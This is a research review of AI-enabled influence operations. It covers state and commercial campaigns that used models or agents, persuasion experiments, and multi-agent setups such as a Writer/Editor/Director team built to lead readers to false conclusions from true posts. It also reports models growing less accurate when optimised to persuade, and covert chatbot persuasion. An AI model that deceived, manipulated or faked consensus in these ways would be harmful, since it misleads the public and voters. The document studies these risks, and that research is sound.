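The co-founder of IntelEye, an Israeli firm, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, and that only about 1,000 worked. This differs from the general description, in which agents create the accounts themselves. The agents left comments for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Commenting on both sides would fit the defensive test the company says it was running, but also an attempt to stir up argument, so it does not settle the dispute over IntelEye's purpose.

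The *Times* reporters called the campaigns crude. The public evidence supports a rating no higher than Category Two for the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, because the summary lists several platforms but no breakout. These campaigns are the closest reported cases to a largely autonomous swarm, but the published descriptions do not establish that the agents remembered earlier exchanges or adapted to reactions. Hundreds of agents following the same instructions in parallel could produce much the same activity without doing either.

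Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks earlier, has a section on AI-enabled influence operations. The Jerusalem Post quotes the company as seeing AI "embedded within automated systems" that produce, adapt and distribute content with minimal human intervention. But the Iranian network that Meta removed at the time was small. Axios's *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the network had four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, and that its operators used AI for some of the content. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Available reports do not establish whether this was the Iranian campaign in the *Times* investigation.

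Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks foreign influence campaigns, counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X for each of Russia and China throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase (*More Sophistication, Less Slop*). The number of posts from these accounts halved. The company concluded that operators were mostly reusing old accounts and were not widely using agents to create new ones. This is evidence against a general shift to agents on X, though the count excludes any agents that blended in well enough to go undetected.

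The officials' account conflicts only partly with the October 2026 paper in which Schroeder and colleagues (the group whose last author is Gerald Walulya) found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The reported campaigns were small, and what unnamed officials say about intelligence may not count as clear evidence because outside researchers cannot check it. The account and the paper come closest to contradicting each other on autonomy, because if agents really did handle every stage, "fully autonomous" fairly describes at least those campaigns, even if people still set the goals.

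The same paper is harder to reconcile with the *Times* on open-weight models. Schroeder and colleagues write that the use of small open-weight models in coordinated real-world campaigns "remains untested". That statement was nearly out of date when it appeared, because IntelEye's co-founder had already confirmed running agents on an open-weight model through real social media accounts. The two sources may differ because DeepSeek's best-known models are too large for an ordinary computer, and so may not count as "small", and because IntelEye claims it was doing research.

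| Campaign | Closest arrangement | Breakout category | Reach found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh fake news | Script producing batches | Three as published; Two on the original definition | Matching videos on several channels; no wider audience |
| Malaysian election platform | Script producing batches, with people choosing targets | Two | Artificial views; no spread into real communities |
| Iranian opposition network | Agents with divided roles, loosely, under human approval | Two | Own media, and private conversations with people who trusted the sender |
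| About 70 fake news sites | Script producing batches | Two | Little observable engagement |
| Chinese and Iranian campaigns in the *Times* | Possibly an early swarm | Two at most, inferred | No breakout reported |
| IntelEye's accounts | Agents working in parallel | One or Two, inferred | Comments that did little to raise engagement |

### Why state media reached furthest

A state broadcaster already has an audience, a schedule and a familiar name, whereas a covert network has to attract strangers before a platform removes its accounts. Social media companies also cannot take a broadcaster's radio programmes off the air. This advantage is larger where few people are online, because a radio script can reach people who would not see posts from fake accounts on X. Schroeder and colleagues cite estimates that 36% of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide,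 and a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was the most widely used source of news.

The Russian state-media operations owed their reach more to the outlets than to AI. Staff and contractors at existing newsrooms used Claude for articles, captions and voiceover scripts, which increased output per employee. Anthropic confirmed that at least one item went on air, but a Telegram post that it matched to the model's output had only about 2,000 views. It could not determine what share of the outlets' work had involved the model. The outlets would presumably have filled the same slots without AI, so their total audience cannot be counted as an effect of AI.

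Openly official accounts had a similar advantage during the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that Iranian diplomatic accounts gained nearly a billion views in 50 days. Their posts included AI-generated memes mocking American leaders. This was propaganda but not an influence operation as defined here, because the diplomats posted under their own names. The war itself drew attention to these accounts, and the total does not separate AI-generated posts from others, so we cannot tell from this figure how many views AI added.

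Operators without a broadcaster can try to reach people through someone else's outlet. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to create fake journalists and placed their stories in American outlets.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases include only campaigns that investigators caught, and each kind of investigator catches a different sort. Anthropic can see how people use its models, including while they plan a campaign, but it cannot follow the content once it leaves the service. It also cannot see private use of open-weight models. It chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they probably overstate how sophisticated typical misuse is.

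Platforms can see accounts but not always who runs them. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that Russian operatives had used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses. These updates revealed campaigns that investigators had not previously attributed to Russia. An earlier count of Russian operations would have missed these campaigns, even if their posts were public.

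Low reach is also hard to interpret when the investigator stops the campaign. Anthropic banned several operators before they could build an audience, so their results cover only the period before the ban. The Bangladesh videos, for example, might or might not have found more viewers in another year.

Undetected campaigns may also bias estimates of reach, but the direction of that bias is unclear. Suppose that 100 campaigns are running and ten of them (10%) reach a wide audience. If successful operators hide better, investigators might catch half of the 90 small campaigns but only two of the ten large ones. Of the 47 cases they found, 4% would have wide reach. If a large audience instead attracts attention, they might catch the same number of small campaigns but eight of the large ones. Of those 53 cases, 15% would have wide reach. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the failure rate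 among known campaigns is not a reliable estimate of the rate among all campaigns.

### Producing content and influencing opinion

Finding every campaign would still not show whether they worked. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), published in *Lawfare* in October, distinguishes AI's effect on the production of influence campaigns from the campaigns' effect on public opinion. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether they influence the public remains an open question.

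Assessments of real campaigns can confuse reach with persuasion. For example, Recorded Future judges that AI has had its clearest strategic impact for Iran in information warfare, citing how quickly the content was produced and how popular it was. Neither shows that viewers changed their minds about the war.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence more strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. To apply this test in Bangladesh, an investigator would need to compare people who saw the videos with similar people who did not, ideally using data on both groups from before the videos appeared. Even then, party supporters might have been more likely to watch in the first place. The test may also be too narrow, since a campaign could make people distrust an election without changing anything they visibly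 do. Opinion surveys would detect some of that distrust, but Anthropic's report contains none, so its cases cannot show whether the audiences they reached came to believe what they saw.

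## How far text from a single model persuades people

Investigators of real campaigns can rarely compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not, but researchers can set up that comparison in an experiment. The experiments below tested text from one model at a time, so their results are a baseline for judging whether a team of agents is more persuasive.

### How a persuasion experiment works

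Researchers recruit people, usually through a company that pays them to take surveys, and randomly assign them to groups. One group reads an article or talks to a chatbot that argues for a position, while the control group reads nothing or chats about something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

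Many experiments also ask for people's views beforehand. Suppose average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is 10 points, because people would have moved 2 points anyway.

However, researchers use "percentage points" to mean either how far average agreement moved along the scale or how much the share of people who agree changed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report both for the same conversation with a chatbot. The conversation moved the average by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they converted the answers to one policy question into votes for or against, the shift was 21 points. The second number is larger because someone near the middle can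 change sides by moving only a little.

*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) reported that a model's arguments made people worse at judging whether claims were true. But only two people in each demographic group read the arguments, with two more as controls, so a difference between "young" and "old" readers may just reflect the individuals chosen.

### Propaganda articles

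In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They gave the model one or two sentences with the original article's main point, and three articles on other subjects as examples of style.

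In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said how far they agreed with the main points of four of the articles without reading anything, as a control, and then read articles on the other two topics. The share who agreed with the main point was 24.4% without an article, 47.4% after the original propaganda and 43.5% after GPT-3's version. When a person discarded the two of GPT-3's 18 articles that did not make the main point, the GPT-3 figure rose to 45.6%, and its difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

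With better-written instructions and only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, above the original. This figure is probably too high because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, which favors articles that scored well partly by chance. A propagandist would have to guess which article would do best.

The claims were also obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Probably few readers had a firm view on this, and some may have agreed because the article was their only information. I expect smaller effects on subjects people already argue about.

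Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to an operation with ties to Russia. Until 20 September 2023, it copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. After that, the operators used GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a slant they specified, and a few published articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions. The site then published 2.4 times as much per day as in its busier period before the change, and covered a wider range of topics.

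The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the change and ten after it. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

These results have three limitations. The operators chose when to adopt AI and changed their sources at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole rise in output. A non-significant difference doesn't establish that the two sets were equally persuasive. The survey also probably tested the site's filler. Wack and colleagues suggest that the rewritten articles mainly made DC Weekly look genuine, in support of a dozen or so carefully crafted fictions, such as a story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Filler only has to pass as news,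 so an operator could accept less persuasive articles in order to publish more of them.

### Conversations and the number of claims

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how much this adds. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Across conditions, the conversations moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

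The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made them persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
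| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Personal information increased persuasion only slightly, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. The reply-picking method matters more for influence operations because it works on models that operators can run privately. It raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model from August 2024.

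Most of the successful changes led the model to make more factual claims, but they also tended to make it less accurate. Across all conversations, an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, with an effect of 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

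The evidence doesn't support the claim that falsehood persuades better than truth. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

A follow-up paper, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). On this evidence, a propagandist neither gains nor loses by using false claims instead of true ones, at least in a private conversation where nobody else can correct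 them.

That project mainly aimed to compare AI with skilled people. Like people who encounter a fake account, its participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved agreement 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI may therefore lose much of its advantage over a skilled person in short social media posts, although one operator can run thousands of AI accounts and could not hire that many champion debaters.

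In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, using campaign adverts as a comparison. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. The chatbots in the first experiment raised support for this by an average of 20 points, and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns, so some of the difference may come from the extra time. Instructing a model to use information did not always make it more persuasive, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

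### Seeming human, being believed and changing behaviour

Researchers separately measure whether readers of AI propaganda think a person wrote it, whether they come to agree with it, and whether they act on it. One can occur without the others, but reports often treat the three as one result.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from real users' tweets. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for those written by people). Neither result shows that anyone changed an opinion. In the contest with debaters, the AI limited to short, slow messages seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale than the unrestricted version, but its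 persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller.

A method that is good at changing people's opinions can be less effective at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Arguing from information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

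The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing the petition. They could compare only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A campaign that reaches only its existing supporters may therefore still lead them to act.

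But people signed within minutes of the conversation, and there is much less evidence on later behaviour. In the project with expert persuaders, AI and professional fundraisers also competed to persuade people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

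| Study | Seemed human | Believed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | Yes | Only whether people spotted false tweets | No |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Partly: whether the writer seemed a native speaker | Yes | No |
| Wack and colleagues | No | Yes | Only willingness to share |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | No | Yes, at once and after a month | No |
| Chen and colleagues, campaign adverts | No | Yes, at once | No |
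| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | No | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | Yes | Yes, at once and after 5 to 10 months | Yes, at once and after 4.5 months |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of use | No | Yes, weekly and at the end | No |

Some studies don't measure how the text affects readers' opinions. For example, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked models to write propaganda and used a classifier to label the results. It labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, which shows that the model will, on request, write text that the classifier counts as propaganda.

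### Paid participants and people who scroll past

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people must "receive" a message and then "accept" it. They argue that traditional campaigning is still much easier to scale up than conversations with chatbots. A survey experiment measures only the second step, because it pays participants to read the message. Goldstein and colleagues excluded anyone who finished their survey in under three minutes, and Wack and colleagues excluded anyone who took less than 90 seconds. These exclusions make sense in a survey, but most of the audience on a social network hardly looks at a message.

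Experiments differ from social media in other ways too. A paid participant sees one message on its own and usually gives an opinion straight afterwards. Someone scrolling through a feed sees it among many others, perhaps with a rebuttal underneath, and may not think about the subject again until an election.

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this at most once per session, and only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end. A control group used the ordinary chatbot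 and had a neutral final conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 point and 21 points, respectively, in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the service, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Lack of opportunity can't explain most of the gap, though. If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

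The rest of the gap probably has two causes. A passing remark contains far less argument than a whole conversation, and some of the remarks were weeks old by the final survey, whereas researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The delay matters because persuasion fades over time. In the study that tested AI against debaters, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months.

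The result does not transfer directly to an influence operation. Fake accounts can raise any subject they like without waiting for it to come up, but nobody pays their targets to keep talking, whereas Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Of the campaigns described earlier, the one that impersonated an Iranian activist came closest to laboratory conditions, because the people it contacted trusted the sender and had a reason to read carefully. Posts from unknown accounts resemble those conditions much less.

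Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the most widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The operator of a deceptive campaign would therefore usually gain more from a larger audience than from more persuasive text.

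### Small effects in close votes

A small effect could still matter in a close vote. In an election with a million voters and a margin of 5,000 votes, 2,501 people switching from the winner to the runner-up would reverse the result, because each switch narrows the margin by two votes. A campaign that changes the votes of a net 1% of the people it targets would have to target about 250,000, a quarter of all voters. If it could achieve 21%, about 12,000 would be enough, but each of them would have to sit through a whole conversation shortly before voting.

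Even then, several other things would have to be true:

- The people reached would have to be voters in that election who did not already support the favoured candidate. The Russian posts of 2016 mostly reached strong Republicans.
- The effect would have to last until polling day, which favours a campaign in the final days.
- Rival campaigns would have to leave the effect in place. A two-sided contest could cancel much of it.
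- Persuasion would have to carry over to the choice of candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, did find effects on candidate preference before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, larger than those typical of video adverts. However, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, their participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign.

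The operator would also have to know in advance which elections would be close, or have the resources to work in many of them.

Getting supporters to vote is another route. The petition results suggest that AI may be better at moving sympathisers to act than at converting opponents, and if so, reaching mostly strong Republicans would matter less. This route would take about twice as many people as switching opponents' votes, since each extra voter narrows the margin by one vote instead of two. Voting also takes more effort than signing a petition and usually happens days or weeks after the conversation.

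Current experiments are too small to settle how far text from a single model persuades people. Velez and colleagues estimated a 1-point effect, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide many close elections. Reliably detecting a half-point shift with the same design would take well over 100,000 participants.

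## Whether several agents deceive better than one model

Text from a single model can already change opinions, so a team of agents is worth running only if it works better. It might do so in three ways. Agents that criticise and revise each other's drafts might write more convincing text. Readers who see the same point from five accounts might conclude that many people agree, even if the text is no better. And a team might adapt faster, because it can try several messages at once and compare the reactions.

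Each of these three advantages needs its own evidence. Revision could improve a text, for example, even if posting it from five accounts instead of one made it no more persuasive. None of the three strictly needs a team, because one model can criticise its own draft, write for fifty accounts and read the number of likes. A fair test therefore has to compare a team with one model that has the same resources.

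### False conclusions from true posts

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far between several agents and one model. Its team of agents tries to make readers believe a false claim by showing them only true statements. A Writer drafts a story from a collection of true posts, and an Editor turns the draft into separate posts. A Director plays the part of a reader and sends back anything untrue or unconvincing.

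Two definitions set out the aim. A fragment of evidence, *e*, is locally true if it is fully consistent with the real state of the world, *G\**, so that *P(e | G\*) = 1*. A set of fragments, *E*, meets the "global lie" condition if it makes a false explanation more probable to the reader than the true one:

*P(false explanation | E) > P(true explanation | E)*

In one example, the posts truthfully described a police officer who was near the offices of the French magazine Charlie Hebdo during the 2015 attack and confronted the gunmen. The reader wrongly concluded that he was the first person they killed.

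The inequality can hold even if the posts left readers' beliefs unchanged or moved them towards the truth. For example, it would still hold if a reader gave the false explanation an 80% chance before reading the posts and a 60% chance afterwards.

Hu and colleagues used 4,950 true Twitter posts about six news events, and took the target claims from rumours about the same events. Fourteen language models were given the role of neutral analyst. Each read the posts, drew its own conclusions and then reported whether it accepted the target claim. Proprietary models accepted the claim in 74.4% of trials on average, and open-weight models in 70.6%. Hu and colleagues describe these as averages that weight each event equally, but equal weighting gives 70.5% and 67.7%, so events with more target claims probably counted for more.

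The researchers also tried a majority vote among five readers and a judge model that received both the posts and the readers' reports. Both checks still accepted more than 60% of the claims. However, the five voters were copies of one model reading the same posts, so they were likely to make the same mistakes.

These rates are hard to interpret because the study had no control group of models that read an ordinary selection of true posts. Some models would probably have accepted a plausible rumour anyway. The targets also included rumours that the original dataset listed as "unverified", not false. One published example treats as false the claim that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a Canadian convert to Islam, which was true.

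### The comparison with a single agent

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the team and measured the success rate again, but only for the Charlie Hebdo attack. High confidence means the reader rated its own certainty at 0.8 or more out of 1.

| Version | Target claim accepted | Accepted with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Without the Editor | 69.7% | 52.5% |
| Without debate | 63.5% | 48.0% |
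| Single agent | 26.8% | 16.6% |

The researchers conclude that effective manipulation comes from specialised agents working together. The 50-point gap between the full team and the single agent is too large to be chance. The percentages in the main results are consistent with about 175 trials per model on this event (35 claims, each read by five copies of the model). With that many trials, the margin of error on a difference is at least 9 points, so the 7-point drop when the Editor is removed could be chance.

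The comparison probably used only one reader model. The paper does not name it, but the full team's two figures match only one row of the main results, that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight model trained to reason. Nobody has shown that the gap would be as large for the other 13 models or the other five events.

The team may also have used much more computation than the single agent. The paper does not give the single agent's instructions or number of attempts. In a separate measurement, the Director first approved the Writer's work after about three rounds and the Editor's after about three more. Each round takes two model calls, one to write and one to evaluate, so the team used about a dozen. If the single agent had only one call, the experiment partly compares revised text with a first draft.

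Extra computing may not explain the whole gap, though. Without debate, the Writer and the Editor presumably worked only once each, and readers still accepted the claim 63.5% of the time. That is 37 points more than with the single agent, for only one extra call. Dividing the task might help that much, or the single agent might have had poor instructions. Testing a single agent with good instructions and a dozen calls would help to distinguish these explanations.

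The experiment mainly tests revision. The posts appeared under several accounts, but the researchers did not vary the number of accounts, so the results do not show whether apparent agreement between accounts contributed to the effect. The results also do not show whether the agents can adapt to real reactions, because the Director only simulated a reader.

### Whether reasoning makes models easier to deceive

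Hu and colleagues also conclude that stronger reasoning increases susceptibility, but their results support this for some model families and contradict it for others. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size.

| Models | Target claim accepted, all events |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5: 3B, 7B, 14B | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| Qwen versions trained to reason: 7B, 14B | 79.2%, 76.8% |
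| GPT-4.1: nano, mini, full size | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku: 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |

Larger open-weight Qwen models and those trained to reason accepted more false claims, whereas the more capable proprietary models accepted fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of all 14 models. The researchers acknowledge this reversal and suggest that open-weight models are good at connecting causes and effects but lack extensive safeguards. They did not test this explanation.

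They also instructed two models to reason step by step, which raised acceptance on the Charlie Hebdo event by 3.1 and 4.7 points, both well within the margin of error. For one of these models, the paper gives a starting figure of 77.0% for this test but 74.9% for the same event in the main results.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning protected models in a different task. One model argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that another model had answered correctly. When the second model used its thinking mode, it gave in less often, by 3.4 points on average if it saw only the argument and by 10.4 points if it also saw the first model's thinking. This is compatible with the Qwen results, because reasoning may help a model defend an answer it knows and also help it find a false pattern in posts about an event it doesn't know.

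Newer models also vary widely in susceptibility. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured persuasion between pairs of models, and in one set of tests the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini was exactly zero in seven pairings. Effects on the open-weight Gemma 4 31B ranged from strongly positive to negative. A success rate for one reader model therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

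### Why model readers cannot stand in for people

Some things that persuade models would be unlikely to persuade a person. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, an argument on its own changed the other model's answer 46.3% of the time. Adding the persuader's real reasoning raised this to 65.8%, but adding meaningless filler of the same length, which a person would probably notice, raised it to 62.3%. Repeating the conclusion over and over worked best, at 70.9%.

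Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. They then had six models predict each person's answers from a profile of that person. When the models were given the person's starting view, five of the six had no significant bias in either direction. But all six predicted that people would change their views more often and by smaller amounts than they did, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

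If a team uses a model as its critic and that model misjudges what convinces people, several rounds of revision could make a text more persuasive to models without making it more persuasive to people.

Other tests of multi-agent persuasion also did not measure whether people were persuaded. *MA²P* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions that used an added agent framework. The framework raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, although the model's scores for logic and helpfulness fell slightly. But the models were always trying to persuade GPT-4o mini, and a judge decided whether they had succeeded. People only chose which version they preferred. Borah and colleagues' multi-agent experiment had pairs of model personas discuss rumours over five rounds, with no human participants.

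### Whether people find a team's text more persuasive

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing revision on human readers. The researchers generated 192 debates about British politics between students and three language models. Each model worked alone, as a team of agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. In the team version, some agents proposed sentences and another picked the most persuasive set.

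People who had not taken part then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements. All nine versions of the models ranked above all 13 students. A separate ranking used the formal rules of argument to decide who had won each debate. In that ranking, the models did substantially worse, while people remained competitive. The team versions had a wider gap between sounding persuasive and winning the argument.

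This is weak evidence that a team's text changes more minds. The readers judged which speaker seemed more persuasive, but nobody measured whether their own opinions changed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such ratings as only a proxy for changes in belief. The readers also agreed only slightly with one another. The team again used more computing than the single model, since several agents contributed to each reply.

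The evidence is better for a simple form of review. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, having a second model pick the most promising reply added 2.3 points to the effect on people's opinions. This method needs only several drafts and a way to choose between them, so an operator might get much of the benefit of revision without a team of agents.

### Several AI voices and human readers

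Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people follow a group. In informational influence, people treat the group's agreement as evidence that the group is right. In normative influence, they go along with it to fit in or avoid disapproval. A campaign that fabricates consensus could use either.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the number of agents unusually well. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Every group received the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of agents changed. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

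People who talked to three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one such agent moved 0.16 points away. This difference was statistically significant, but five agents did not move people significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents put so much pressure on people that some resisted. The number of agents made a significant difference on only one of the two topics.

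The size of the effect is doubtful. The gap of 0.67 points is about 13% of the scale, as large as the entire effect of a typical persuasive conversation in the bigger experiments described earlier. With about 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 points or more, and studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The researchers also made several comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would be significant by chance.

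People felt more normative pressure with five agents than with one. Of those with a single agent, 3% described feeling pressure to agree, compared with 12% of those with three agents and 20% of those with five. They reported no significant increase in informational influence, possibly because they knew the agents were AI, so agreement between them looked like repetition. Readers who mistake five fake accounts for five people might treat their agreement as evidence, in which case the experiment underestimates the effect of a covert campaign. But some of the pressure probably came from the chat's host, who pointed out that the agents all agreed.

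*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a larger study, separates the number of advisers from their agreement and finds that agreement matters more. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The number of advisers made no significant difference to most measures of how much people relied on them. On the income predictions, people switched to the advisers' answer 54% of the time with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five.

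Unanimous panels influenced people much more than divided panels did. The table shows how often people in the three-adviser group kept a correct answer when most of their advisers were wrong.

| Prediction | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 32% | 65% |

Many more people kept the right answer when one adviser dissented. But whether the advisers agreed depended on the answers they happened to reach, not on random assignment by Tsuchiya and Baba, so the cases that misled every adviser may also have been more misleading for people. Here too, the participants knew that the advisers were AI. They also had a reason to want the correct answer, which someone reading political posts may not have.

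Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, did assign agreement among agents at random. They put each of 127 people in a group chat with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout; in another, only one did; and in the third, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. The changes were smaller and less consistent on value questions, such as policy preferences.

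Political campaigns often concern values, so the weaker result may be more relevant. The experiment also had no group with a single agent. Three opponents presumably presented more opposing arguments than one, so some of the effect may have come from the extra arguments. When the agents sounded scripted or repetitive, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view.

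The result could therefore depend on whether people recognise the voices as AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they judged to be AI, but more willing if the expression was close to what the group was already using. Their resistance to AI partners weakened with continued exposure. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites mixed results from earlier experiments on whether people conform to groups of robots. One experiment found no significant conformity, another found some, and in a third, children conformed but adults tended to resist.

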